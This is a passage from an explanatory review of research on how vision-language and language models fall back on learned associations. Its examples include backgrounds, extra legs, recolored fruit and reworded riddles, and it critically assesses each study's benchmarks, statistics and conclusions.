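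The gap between CLIP and ImageNet models can also reverse. When Wang and colleagues used OpenAI's set of prompts instead of a single template, one large CLIP model pretrained on a filtered dataset called DFN-5B lost only 4.2 points, less than any of their ImageNet models.

### Model size and training data

Larger CLIP models had smaller accuracy drops on CounterAnimal. Among those pretrained on LAION-2B, the drop fell from 20.0 points for ViT-B/16 to 10.6 for ViT-bigG. More data of the same kind helped little. LAION-2B is five times the size of LAION-400M, but pretraining on it instead reduced the drop by only 0.9 points for ViT-B/16 and 1.6 for ViT-L/14.

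*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It tested 194 public image-text classifiers, ranging from 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters, on three tasks. One was ImageNet, which measured general accuracy. Another was CelebA, where the classifiers had to judge whether a celebrity has blonde hair. Gender was the misleading attribute, and accuracy was usually lowest for blonde men.

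The task in UrbanCars is to classify a car as a city type, such as a compact or a sedan, or a country type, such as a pickup. Each image has two misleading attributes, the background and a second object, such as a traffic light or a cow. Two kinds of car, two backgrounds and two kinds of object make eight groups.

Sarridis and colleagues ranked the models by size and by score and computed the correlation between the rankings, which is 1 if they agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated:

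| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst group | UrbanCars worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of pretraining data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

ImageNet accuracy was a poor predictor of worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars. Three models with ImageNet accuracies between 83 and 85 per cent scored 86.4, 73.6 and 31.2 per cent in their worst UrbanCars groups.

Models of different sizes often differ in other ways, so Sarridis and colleagues also compared models that differed only in size. They found 11 series of such models, which give 26 pairs of a smaller and a larger model. The larger model did better on ImageNet in 25 of the 26 pairs. On CelebA, its worst-group accuracy was higher in 10 pairs and lower in 16. On UrbanCars, it was higher in 12, lower in 13 and unchanged in one, with an average fall of 4.2 points.

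That average is weak evidence that larger models do worse. The 26 pairs reuse the same models, so one odd result counts several times. Five of the series were trained on WebLI, a Google dataset, and they account for the whole fall. In the other 17 pairs, scores rose by about 1.5 points on average. Scores also vary widely within a series; the four LAION-2B models, from smallest to largest, scored 72.8, 48.8, 70.0 and 78.4 per cent. The nearly even split between rises and falls is a better summary, and it suggests that size makes no consistent difference on this test.

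Prompt wording also affects the result. With 80 prompt templates from ImageNet, the correlation between model size and UrbanCars accuracy rose from 0.05 to 0.19 but remained the weakest of the three correlations.

Model size correlated most strongly with accuracy on UrbanCars images in which the background and object both match the car, at 0.52. The correlation was 0.49 when only the background conflicted, 0.25 when only the object conflicted, and 0.16 when both did. Sarridis and colleagues infer that larger models get better at using context. But all four correlations are positive, so larger models were not generally worse on conflicting images.

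UrbanCars images are composites, like those in Waterbirds, with the car and a second object pasted onto the scene. A large cow pasted beside a car looks strange, and a model that responds to it may be reacting to its prominence more than to any link between cows and pickups. CounterAnimal uses real photographs and a thousand possible labels, so a larger model can improve its score just by telling similar animals apart more reliably. These differences may explain why size helps on CounterAnimal but not on UrbanCars.

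The two studies also compared very different amounts of data. Sarridis and colleagues included in their correlations some models pretrained on only 13 million images, which average 3.8 per cent on ImageNet and recognise almost nothing in any setting. Wang and colleagues compared collections of 400 million and two billion images. More data could matter a great deal when the collection is small and little after that.

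### Filtered pretraining data

The quality of pretraining data may matter more than the amount. Sarridis and colleagues report that models pretrained on DFNDR-2B, a filtered collection, averaged 78.7 per cent accuracy on their worst UrbanCars group, while models pretrained on the unfiltered CommonCrawl-2.5B averaged 54.1 per cent. They attribute the 25-point difference to curation alone.

Their other results do not support that. DFN-2B comes from the same filtering method, and its models averaged 62.8 per cent. DFNDR-2B adds a step called reinforcement, which supplements the data with the outputs of other models, so most of the 25 points coincide with that step or with differences between the models. DataComp-1B and CommonPool-1B are a closer comparison because they are filtered and unfiltered versions of the same pool. Both averaged 62.0 per cent on UrbanCars, but on CelebA the filtered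 version scored 81.1 per cent and the unfiltered version 52.7.

The evidence for filtering is more consistent on CounterAnimal. Among the ViT-L/14 models, the drop was 16.0 points with LAION-2B, 10.2 with DFN-2B and 9.4 with DataComp-1B. Filtering probably helps, but how much depends on the test. These comparisons do not show whether it weakens the associations or mainly makes the model better at recognising objects.

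### Questions collected from a model's errors

These tests all start from an association that somebody already suspected, but *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) starts from a model's mistakes. GPT-4o got 11,225 wrong out of 55,911 multiple-choice questions about pictures, taken from four existing tests. It then proposed misleading features that could explain the errors, which left 1,717 candidates, and human reviewers accepted 194. For example, a model may answer that it is raining because a person is holding an umbrella, even though the picture clearly shows sunshine.

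To check each case, Yang and colleagues had an image generator make ten pictures with the misleading feature and ten without it, all with the same correct answer. They kept a case if the feature lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more. The resulting test, SpuriVerse, has 124 types of misleading feature, each with its original question and ten generated pictures that contain it.

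With ten pictures on each side, a 30-point gap is a difference of three pictures. If the feature had no effect and all three models were right 70 per cent of the time, about three cases in ten would still pass by chance. Almost two-thirds actually passed, so most of the 124 types probably reflect a real effect, but some may not.

The test also covers more than associations learned from data. In its largest category, which makes up 37 per cent of the types, the model focuses on the most eye-catching object in the scene instead of the one the question is about. Another category consists of look-alikes, such as a mannequin that a model mistakes for a person.

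Yang and colleagues tested 15 models that were current in early 2025. On the 124 original questions, every model scored below the 40.7 per cent expected from random guessing. The best closed model, Qwen-VL-Max, scored 37.1 per cent, and two open models scored 37.9. On questions drawn at random from the same sources, all 15 models scored between 64 and 85 per cent.

GPT-4o scored low because the questions were selected from those it had already got wrong. On its second attempt it answered 15.3 per cent correctly, level with the weakest model. On the generated pictures of the same 124 types, it scored 47.0 per cent, the third-best result of the 15 models. The other models' below-chance scores are more informative because the questions were not selected directly for those models' errors. These scores show that other models tend to choose the same wrong answers as GPT-4o.

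Questions selected because a model got them wrong cannot show how common the failure is. Suppose a collection contains 100 pictures of people with umbrellas in sunshine. The model's test score will be low whether it gets 2 of them wrong or 90, because only the wrong ones can enter the test. Measuring how often umbrellas mislead the model would also require counting the pictures it got right.

The 124 confirmed cases are about one in 450 of the original questions, but this ratio does not measure how often such cases occur either. The screening may have missed many, and ordinary tests contain few pictures that conflict with an association.

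Yang and colleagues also tried to correct the errors. A prompt that warned GPT-4o about misleading features raised its accuracy on the original questions from 16.1 to 41.9 per cent. Fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, had a larger effect. When they fine-tuned an open model, Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, on the generated pictures for some of the types, its accuracy on original questions of other types rose from 35.2 to 78.4 per cent.

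They conclude that the model learned a general skill of attending to the whole scene. It might instead have learned to avoid the most obvious answer, which would be enough to do well because the tempting answer was wrong in every training example. That habit would lower accuracy on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is usually right, and the model's accuracy on them did fall, from 81.2 to 67.2 per cent. When the training set also included ordinary questions, the model scored 64.8 per cent on the held-out types and 74.5 per cent on ordinary questions.

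The fall is consistent with the simpler explanation but does not prove it, because training on artificial pictures may have made the model worse at real ones. Testing the model on new aligned cases would help distinguish between these explanations, since a model that attends to the whole scene should still answer "raining" when a picture shows both an umbrella and rain.

### Looking for associations nobody has named

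Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, search for associations without labels or a list of suspects. The method starts with a word, such as "person", and a collection of images that all fit it. One model writes a caption for every image, and another extracts the objects, settings and descriptions that the captions mention. The image-text classifier under study then ranks the images by how well they match the word. For each extracted item $e$, the method compares how often it appears among the top-ranked images and in the whole collection:

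$$\Delta(e)=p_{\text{top}}(e)-p_{\text{all}}(e)$$

If 30 per cent of the top-ranked images show a smile and 20 per cent of the whole collection do, $\Delta$ is 10 points, and the model associates the word with smiling. Parent and colleagues report a difference only if it is statistically significant and, usually, at least five points.

The captioning model has associations of its own and may mention smiles too often or too rarely. Parent and colleagues show that this need not reverse the result. If the captioner mentions an item in a share $\alpha$ of the images that contain it and a share $\beta$ of those that don't, the expected observed difference is

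$$\Delta_{\text{observed}}(e)=(\alpha-\beta)\,\Delta_{\text{true}}(e)$$

With $\alpha=0.8$ and $\beta=0.1$, a true difference of 10 points would appear as 7. The measured difference has the correct sign whenever $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$. But the proof assumes that the captioner makes errors at the same rates in the top-ranked images as in the rest. This could be false if the captioner and classifier learned similar associations from similar web data.

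In a collection of faces, one model ranked smiling people higher for the word "good". For "person", it ranked images of Asian women higher, and their share of the top-ranked images was 19 percentage points above their share of the whole collection. Parent and colleagues repeated the search for "person" on a second collection of faces, and 14 of the 15 comparable associations had the same direction as in the first. On Waterbirds, the method extracted "water", "ocean", "trees" and "forest" without any information about backgrounds. This is a modest success, because these things appear in most of the pictures.

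Parent and colleagues also tested whether the items they found could predict which images a model ranks in its top 5 per cent. With 16 items, the average score was 0.93, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score measures how well the items describe the ranking, and some of those items may be sensible, such as rings for the word "jewelry". The method can suggest which groups to compare, but it does not measure accuracy or harm, so somebody still has to label the images and count the errors.

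Agarwal and colleagues look at single predictions instead. They divide a picture into clusters of patches that the model represents similarly, and hide each cluster in turn. The more the picture's match with the caption falls when a cluster is hidden, the more that cluster matters. They then check whether the clusters that matter most lie mainly on the object or on the background.

A CLIP ViT-B/16 model misclassified 32.1 per cent of the easy photographs in CounterAnimal and 46.6 per cent of the hard ones. The background accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the errors in each group, or about 2.0 of every hundred easy photographs and 3.4 of every hundred hard ones. It therefore accounted for only 1.4 of the 14.5 extra errors per hundred among the hard photographs.

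Pose may explain some of the other gaps in accuracy. The easy flamingos stand in water and the hard ones appear against the sky, so the two groups differ in posture as well as background. The method also found correct answers that rested on the background, which an error count would miss. For example, CLIP recognised a water ouzel by the water around it.

To separate such causes, Agarwal and colleagues extended their edited images into a dataset called COVAR, which varies each object's size, viewpoint and orientation as well as the background. For OpenAI's ViT-B/16, changing the viewpoint halved accuracy, from 52 to 26 per cent, but the background's share of the errors rose only from 15.6 to 16.8 per cent. Shrinking the object lowered accuracy by about the same amount and raised the background's share to 33.9 per cent.

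This fits the theory that a model relies on the background when the object is hard to make out. But when the object is smaller, the background also fills more of the picture, so the region that supports a wrong answer is more likely to be in the background, whatever caused the error.

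## Images edited to contradict what is usual

Photos of polar bears on grass may differ from photos of polar bears on snow in distance, light or posture as well as in background. A paired edit removes most of the unintended differences. The experimenter changes a single property of a picture and asks a model the same question about both versions. The edited version is a counterfactual image, such as a picture of a dog altered to have five legs.

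Editing an image also makes wrong answers easier to interpret. If a dog is edited to have five legs, a model that counts badly should sometimes answer "three" or "six". A model that relies on the association between dogs and four legs should nearly always give the canonical answer, "four", which is the one usually true of dogs. Waterbirds cannot separate these explanations because it has only two labels, so each image has only one possible wrong answer.

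Comparing a usual picture with its edited version does not control for the effects of editing, which may leave smudged edges or odd proportions in only one of the two. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) reduces this problem by having the same image generator, Gemini, also remake the usual pictures. The edit also changes the correct answer, and five legs may be harder to count than four on any animal.

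### The purple lemon

Yamada, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *When are Lemons Purple?*, showed CLIP a picture of a lemon next to an aubergine. Given five colours to complete a sentence about the lemon's colour, CLIP selected purple. For the aubergine, it selected yellow.

The next test used 494 pictures, each showing photographs of two fruits or vegetables side by side, drawn from 13 kinds. CLIP named the colour of a single object almost perfectly. With two objects, its accuracy fell below the 20 per cent expected from random guessing, and about 80 per cent of the time it named the colour of the other object.

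Yamada and colleagues call this concept association bias. An image-text classifier compares the whole picture with the whole caption. The word "lemon" already matches the yellow fruit, and the model associates "purple" with aubergines. The caption "purple lemon" therefore matches both objects, while "yellow lemon" matches only the lemon. The association between aubergines and purple misleads CLIP here, although the one between lemons and yellow would have given the right answer.

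To test this explanation, the researchers generated images of fruit and vegetables in unusual colours, such as a red lemon beside a green aubergine. CLIP chose each of the two colours about equally often. The association therefore explains why the earlier errors all went in one direction, but even without it, CLIP could not tell which colour belonged to which object.

The bias also affected questions about parts of objects, such as the wheels of a car. It was strongest in models trained contrastively, like CLIP, and nearly absent in OFA, which learned only by generating text. OFA also differs from the other models in design, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training objective.

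A word written in a picture can mislead a model in a similar way. Captions often repeat words that are visible in the picture, so a classifier may label a mug as a radio if it has a note saying "radio" stuck to it. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) measured a related effect by writing the subject's name above each picture, such as "Adidas" above a logo with a fourth stripe. Mean accuracy on their tests fell from 17.1 to 12.6 per cent.

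### One leg too many

In their main tests, Vo and colleagues showed seven kinds of picture to Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

| Pictures | What differs from the usual version | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | One extra leg on a bird or mammal | 2.12% |
| Logos | Changed shapes in the logos of car and shoe brands | 6.13% |
| Flags | One star or stripe more or fewer | 9.25% |
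| Chess and xiangqi pieces | One piece missing or replaced | 26.25% |
| Game boards | One row or column more or fewer | 2.26% |
| Optical illusions | In half of them, the well-known answer is wrong | 50.87% |
| Patterned grids | One cell breaks the pattern of the others | 22.44% |

All five models correctly answered every question about 66 unedited pictures, so they could recognise the subjects. On the edited pictures, their mean accuracy across the seven tasks was 17.05 per cent, and 75.70 per cent of their answers were the ones Vo and colleagues had defined as biased.

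The 2.12 per cent for animals comes almost entirely from GPT-4.1, which scored 9.5 per cent. The other four models scored below 1 per cent. About 94 per cent of the wrong answers were the animal's usual number of legs. People counted the legs almost perfectly after looking at a picture for two seconds.

The models answered correctly on 78 per cent of the original optical illusions and 24 per cent of the changed ones. Most of them gave the textbook answer whether or not it was true of the picture. The overall score for optical illusions averages these two results, so it looks like random guessing.

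Vo and colleagues invented the patterned grids, so no model could have learned from pretraining what a particular cell usually contains. Yet 43 per cent of the answers matched the pattern of the surrounding cells. Models evidently also extend patterns they find within a picture. This could explain some of the errors on game boards and striped flags, which also contain repeating patterns.

Removing or heavily changing the background raised mean accuracy by 21 points and lowered the share of biased answers by 41 points, so other wrong answers replaced many of the biased ones. Removing the background makes the subject harder to recognise but also leaves less to distract the model, and the test does not separate these effects.

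Vo and colleagues also tested whether information about the extra leg is lost before it reaches the language model. They trained a simple classifier on the output of the image encoder in LLaVA-OneVision-S, a small vision-language model. The classifier distinguished four-legged from five-legged mammals 95.3 per cent of the time, but the complete model was right 49.7 per cent of the time and called 99.4 per cent of the five-legged animals four-legged. A classifier trained on the last layer of the language model still reached 89.1 per cent, so most of the information was present just before the model answered.

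The researchers conclude that the language model overrides what the image encoder detects. But the classifier learned from thousands of labelled pictures made by one image generator, so it may have picked up traces of the editing instead of the leg. The complete model also distinguished four rectangles from five only 65.5 per cent of the time, although no association applies to rectangles, so some of its trouble with legs is probably poor counting.

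GPT-5 did better, with a mean of 30.7 per cent, but it scored 84.7 per cent on chess pieces and only 4.8 per cent on animals. Moondream-2B, a much smaller model whose training included counting, scored 74.4 per cent on animals, so the pictures contain enough detail for a model to count the legs.

### CounterCount

A fifth leg is thin and easy to lose among the other four, so the animal test may be unusually hard. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of edits. Its 554 pairs of pictures show 379 subjects, including a giraffe with five heads, a car with six wheels and a cottage with three chimneys. An image generator made the usual picture in each pair and then edited it to make the other. People checked every pair and had the generator try again if the count was unclear. Unlike SpuriVerse, *CounterCount* did not select pictures because a model had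 failed on them, so selection does not lower the scores.

For each question, the models choose how many of a certain part the subject has from four numbers, including the correct count and the usual one. Alzahrani and colleagues tested 14 models with publicly available parameters and two closed models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. They turned reasoning off for the main runs.

| | Usual pictures | Edited pictures |
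|---|---|---|
| People | 98.9% | 97.5% |
| Mean of the 16 models | 91.6% | 49.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 47.5% |

Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest of all the models on the usual pictures, but on the edited ones it scored well below Gemma-4-31B's 64.6 per cent. A model that knows the subject can answer correctly on the usual pictures without counting, so accuracy on them is a poor measure of how well it counts.

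The human scores somewhat overstate how well one unprepared person would do. Each score is based on the majority answers of 25 people. If each person were independently right only 70 per cent of the time, the majority would still be right about 98 per cent of the time. The participants had also passed a trial with ten pictures, six of them edited, so they knew that unusual counts would occur. Even so, the scores show that the edited parts are visible and that people agree on how many there are.

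On the edited pictures, the models gave the canonical count in 39.1 per cent of their answers and another wrong count in 11.4 per cent. The canonical count thus made up 77 per cent of the errors, compared with the third expected if the models had chosen at random among the three wrong options. When the models had to write a number themselves, they were right 46.8 per cent of the time and gave the canonical count 39.3 per cent of the time, so the four options did not cause this pattern.

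Missing parts misled the models more often than extra ones. The models gave the canonical answer 64 to 67 per cent of the time when the edit removed parts, as with a three-legged animal, and 22 to 36 per cent of the time when it added them. Alzahrani and colleagues suggest that a missing part is easier to overlook.

This difference is also some of the best evidence for the association. A model that overlooks a dog's fifth leg will answer "four" even if it has learned nothing about how many legs dogs usually have. If the dog has three legs, overlooking one would give the answer "two", so a model that answers "four" is reporting a leg that is not in the picture. The model might reasonably infer that the fourth leg is hidden behind another, but that inference also depends on having learned how many legs the animal should have.

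Counting ability also affects accuracy on edited pictures, which fell from 69 per cent when the correct count was two to 20 per cent when it was seven or more. Models were right about only 20 per cent of the edited insects and other crawling creatures, against 82 per cent of the edited buildings. This gap need not mean that the association is stronger for insects, because an insect has many thin legs to count, while a cottage usually has one chimney.

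*Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports a second paired test, which covers counting as well as missing objects, details of clothing, everyday products and brain scans. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 78.3 per cent on the original pictures to 46.7 per cent on the edited ones, and Claude Sonnet 4's from 70.7 to 46.6 per cent. The prompts draw attention to the usual answer before asking the question, which may make the drop larger than neutral wording would. Both models also missed more than a fifth of the original questions, so some of their errors on the edited pictures must have causes other than learned associations.

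### A two-route estimate

CounterCount's results allow a rough estimate of how often the models answer from the association. The calculation is an illustration and does not come from the study. Suppose a share $q$ of the answers comes from the association and always gives the canonical count. The rest come from looking at the picture, which gives the correct count at a rate $v$. Then

$$A_{\text{usual}}=q+(1-q)\,v=0.916,\qquad A_{\text{edited}}=(1-q)\,v=0.495$$

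Subtracting the second equation from the first gives $q=0.421$. Dividing 0.495 by the remaining share, 0.579, gives $v=0.855$. On these assumptions, the models answer from the association 42.1 per cent of the time, and when they use the image instead, they count correctly 85.5 per cent of the time.

The two accuracies fit automatically, because the calculation uses them to find $q$ and $v$. The types of error provide a small independent check:

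| Answers on edited pictures | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 49.5% | 49.5% |
| Canonical count | 42.1% | 39.1% |
| Other wrong count | 8.4% | 11.4% |

The prediction is close, but it gives three too many canonical answers per hundred. It assumes that models use the association equally often on both kinds of picture, that they count equally well on both, and that a miscount never equals the canonical number. If counting succeeds 86.2 per cent of the time on usual pictures and 81.3 per cent on edited ones, and $q$ is 39.1 per cent, the figures match exactly. A slightly lower success rate on edited pictures is plausible, since many edits add parts and larger numbers are harder to count.

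The assumption about miscounts matters more. If miscounts are spread evenly across the three wrong options, 5.7 of the 39.1 percentage points of canonical answers are ordinary miscounts. The share of all answers that come from the association then drops to 33.4 per cent, and answers based on the edited picture are correct 74.3 per cent of the time. A range of about a third to two-fifths is therefore more realistic for the association's share than a single figure.

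This range averages over very different cases, since the share of canonical answers was about two or three times as high for missing parts as for extra ones. The models may also always combine the picture with learned associations, as in Bayes' rule, rather than rely on one or the other. That could produce the same percentages if the evidence from the picture were strong enough to decide the answer in some cases and too weak in others.

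### Attempts to make the models look

If the models can see the parts but rely on the association, drawing attention to the parts should help. Alzahrani and colleagues tried this in several ways:

| Change | Models tested | Accuracy on edited pictures | Canonical answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur everything except the counted parts | 16 | +4.3 points | −4.8 points |
| Warn that counts may be unrealistic | 16 | +4.3 points | −4.8 points |
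| Turn reasoning on | 4 | +3.8 points | −3.2 points |
| Increase attention to the counted parts | 14 | +3.3 points | −4.0 points |

As expected, all four changes narrowed the 42-point gap between usual and edited pictures, but each closed only about a tenth of it. The blurring was a limited test because the parts left sharp, such as a bird's legs, often still suggest the subject.

Replacing the subject's name in the question, for instance "parrot" with "animal", made almost no difference. Alzahrani and colleagues take this to mean that the knowledge comes from the visual side of the model and not from language alone. The result shows that the picture is enough to trigger the canonical answer. But it does not show which part of the model holds the association, because the language part could still supply the number two once the model has recognised a parrot.

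In a vision-language model, attention weights control how much each part of the input contributes to the next step. Two of the models gave more weight to the counted parts when they answered correctly, by 35 per cent in one and 20 per cent in the other. In the attention experiment, Alzahrani and colleagues raised these weights artificially and reported the best of 12 settings for each model, which inflates the result. If each setting had no real benefit and changed one answer in ten at random, the best of 12 unrelated settings would still show a gain of about two points on 554 pictures. The real settings were similar to one another, which reduces the inflation, but part of the 3.3-point gain is probably due to chance.

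The evidence on reasoning is mixed. In tests by Vo and colleagues, accuracy rose with the length of a model's reasoning, to about 40 per cent on some questions, and then declined. Models may reason longest about the questions they find hardest, so the decline does not show that long reasoning causes errors. In the same study, instructing models to ignore prior knowledge raised accuracy by only 1.9 points, while worked examples in the prompt helped GPT-4.1 much more than o4-mini.

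Some errors may come from a lack of visual detail. In the tests by Sun and colleagues, enlarging the relevant part of the image helped the closed models, but it had little effect on several open models or made them perform worse. A model may therefore fail to use the extra detail.

### How much rare pictures matter

Five-legged dogs hardly ever occur outside such tests, so a model could fail on all of them and still be reliable in ordinary use. The association even appears useful under the two-route estimate. A model that always used the image rather than the association would score 85.5 per cent on every kind of picture. If a share $c$ of the pictures conflicts with the association, the mixed strategy scores $91.6-42.1c$ per cent, which is higher when $c$ is below 14.5 per cent. Few everyday collections of animal photographs would contain that many exceptions.

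But people choose which pictures to ask about. Someone who asks a model to count the bolts on a wheel may be checking whether one is missing, and a model that answers with the usual number of bolts is least reliable when one is. CounterCount cannot show how often this happens, but it does show that a high score on usual pictures can come largely from knowing the subject. That matters for interpreting the score even if exceptions are rare.

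*Seeing is Believing* (Ma, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the objection more directly with 4,500 questions about rare but real scenes, such as water that appears to flow upwards in a magic show. The researchers first looked for photographs on the web and generated pictures only where they found too few. One question is about a boy who has written 110 as the answer to a sum. Most models they tested gave the correct result, 114, instead of what he wrote.

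Models do not all learn the same associations, so Ma and colleagues first asked each model every question without the picture. They discarded the questions the model answered correctly, then measured how often it repeated its first answer on the remaining questions when given the picture. GPT-5.5 answered 69.9 per cent of these correctly and repeated its first answer on 26.0 per cent, so repeated answers made up about 87 per cent of its errors. They would have made up a third if it had chosen evenly among the wrong options. The weakest of the 24 models, a small version of LLaVA-OneVision, repeated its first answer on 72.1 per cent of its questions.

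These results make it unlikely that the failure is limited to impossible animals, though they combine photographs with generated pictures. The questions are still about exceptions, so the results do not show how common such errors are in ordinary use.

The overall figures in Ma and colleagues' paper suggest that larger models are less influenced by learned associations, although the paper also states that they are not. That statement fits only some categories of question. In all six families of open models, the largest model repeated its first answer less often than the smallest. In InternVL3.5, for example, the share fell from 51.5 to 30.0 per cent. In CounterCount, too, larger models did better in every open family except Gemma-3.

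The two closed models in CounterCount date from June and July 2026, so its figures may not hold for models released since September. *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) tested GPT-6.1 on a different task, listing and counting coloured shapes in 50 crowded artificial scenes. The model listed every shape correctly in 20 scenes but stated the wrong totals in 19 of those 20. Such scenes have no usual number of shapes, so a learned association cannot explain these errors. A recent model can evidently still have the right information and report the wrong count, but the test does not show whether it would miss the fifth leg on a dog.

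## Familiar puzzles reworded so that the known answer is wrong

Researchers can edit puzzles much as they edit pictures. Changing a few words makes the well-known answer wrong, while most of the text still matches what a model read in pretraining. The original puzzle is the aligned case, and the altered one is the conflicting case. Editing text leaves no visual artifacts, and poor vision cannot explain the errors of a model that reads text directly. The altered puzzle can also be easier than the original, so a lower score on it is hard to attribute to difficulty.

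### Riddles without the trick

Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, applied this design to 30 riddles from the internet. They illustrate it with a cowboy who rides into town on Friday, stays for three days and rides out on Friday. This is possible because Friday is the name of his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so Friday can simply be the day of the week. (In the pair they actually tested, he arrives on a Sunday and stays for one night.)

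Nine models answered each of the 60 questions ten times, giving one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation each time. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, marked the answers, and its marks agreed closely with those of a person who checked 240 of the answers. The researchers also gave 100 adults six questions each, three genuine and three altered. The table includes six of the nine models, and its last column comes from a separate test of how well the models remembered the genuine riddles.

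| | Genuine riddles | Altered riddles | Riddles recalled almost word for word |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% | not tested |
| Mean of the nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3% | 47.0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 10% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4% | 50.4% | 10% |

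All nine models did worse on the altered riddles. About 91 per cent of their errors on these riddles were answers that assumed a trick. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 91 per cent overall, lost only 10 points. Excluding that model, the mean score on the altered riddles would be about 46 per cent.

People did better than the models on the altered riddles, but the comparison is less direct than it looks because Fascendini and colleagues discarded answers from participants who already knew the riddle. The remaining participants had no old answer to recall. Their score of 80.5 per cent shows that the altered questions make sense to a reader who doesn't know the originals, but it is little evidence of how someone who knows the cowboy riddle by heart would answer the version with Monday.

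### Recall that helps and harms

To measure recall, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40 per cent of each genuine riddle's words and asked it to continue word for word. They scored the continuation's similarity to the real text from 0 to 1, and counted 0.8 or more as almost word for word. All nine models reached 0.8 on a riddle about an echo, but there were other riddles on which no model did.

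The researchers then compared how well a model recalled each riddle with how it answered. When recall was one standard deviation higher, the odds of solving the original riddle were 1.43 times as high, while the odds of answering the altered version correctly were 0.76 times as high. Starting from the average scores, this is a rise from about 85 to 89 per cent on the original and a fall from about 51 to 44 per cent on the altered version.

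Remembering a riddle is therefore associated with answering the original correctly and the reworded version incorrectly. Most tests with edited images infer an association from the errors alone, but here the researchers also measured how well each model knew each riddle. The effect is modest, and because the researchers didn't vary recall experimentally, other differences between famous and obscure riddles might contribute to it. For example, the reworded versions of famous riddles might be harder to answer. The analysis gives each riddle and each model its own baseline, which removes part of this problem.

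A model that can recall a riddle won't necessarily give the original answer to an altered version. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each recalled 13 of the 30 riddles almost word for word, but on the altered versions Claude scored 34.6 per cent and Gemini 86.0 per cent. By the study's estimates, Claude looked for a trick in 78 per cent of its answers to altered riddles, and Gemini in 3 per cent.

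### Solutions copied from the original

A wrong answer to an altered riddle could be an ordinary mistake, so it helps to look at how the model reached it. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) does this with 97 well-known puzzles and trivial versions of them, called unpuzzles. In one of the original puzzles, 100 people walk past 100 closed lockers. The first person opens every locker, the second closes every second one, the third toggles every third one, and so on. Ten lockers are open at the end. In the unpuzzle, only the first two people walk past, so 50 lockers stay open, but a Gemini model answered "10" to both.

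All ten models in the main comparison did worse on the unpuzzles than on the original puzzles. The gap ranged from 13 points for OpenAI's o3 to 62 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Four people read the full solutions from eight of the models and looked for assumptions or steps that belonged to the original puzzle. They found them in 80 of Gemini 1.5 Pro's 97 solutions and in 34 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave a wrong answer with almost exactly the original puzzle's solution in 40 cases, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 20.

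Copied steps can also lead to a correct answer, which a test that marks only final answers would count as a success. Another puzzle has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons on an island. Whenever two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour, and the question is whether all of them can end up the same colour. They cannot, and the usual proof uses remainders after division by three. With 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, they can, because each purple one can meet a yellow one and both turn maroon. OpenAI's o1 answered yes to this version, but it used the old argument about remainders and never mentioned the pairing.

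To check whether the models could solve the easy problems at all, Malek and colleagues reworded 64 unpuzzles so that they no longer resembled the originals. The chameleons, for example, became football fans who switch to a third team when they meet a rival. The table gives the percentage correct for five of the nine models in this comparison.

| | Original puzzle | Unpuzzle | Reworded unpuzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
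| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |
| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |
| Mean of the nine models | 68% | 52% | 62% |

Every model scored higher without the familiar wording, by about 11 points on average. This is good evidence that the wording itself causes errors, although the way the researchers built the two sets widens the difference. The instructions for writing unpuzzles were to check that large models still gave the old solution or answer, and to try another edit if they did not. The procedure for the reworded versions was to start again if the model that wrote one failed to solve it. As with SpuriVerse, this selection means the scores do not measure how common such failures are. Fascendini and colleagues describe no such screening for their riddles.

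In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) made several changes to each puzzle instead of one, producing 149 variants of 25 puzzles. They report nearly perfect scores for the leading models on the originals. On the variants, the six closed models scored between 29.5 per cent (GPT-4o) and 59.7 per cent (o3). The study has no reworded control set, so ordinary mistakes may account for some of the difference.

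In one of their examples, a condemned man must choose between a room of raging fires, a room of trained shooters with loaded guns, and a room of lions that haven't eaten for three days. In the familiar version, the lions haven't eaten for three years and are dead. One model chose the lions in the altered version too, claiming that after three days they would be dead or too weak to be dangerous. The model had evidently processed the changed number, since its explanation used it, but it justified the familiar answer with a false claim about lions.

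### Whether the change could be a slip

Someone who receives a near-quotation of a famous riddle may reasonably suspect that the sender misremembered it. The sender asks "How is this possible?", but nothing needs explaining if a cowboy arrives on Friday and leaves three days later on Monday. Suppose that 90 of every 100 people who send this version meant to ask the original riddle. Replying that the horse is named Friday would then give those 90 the answer they wanted. In a test made up of deliberate changes, answering the original riddle fails nearly every time.

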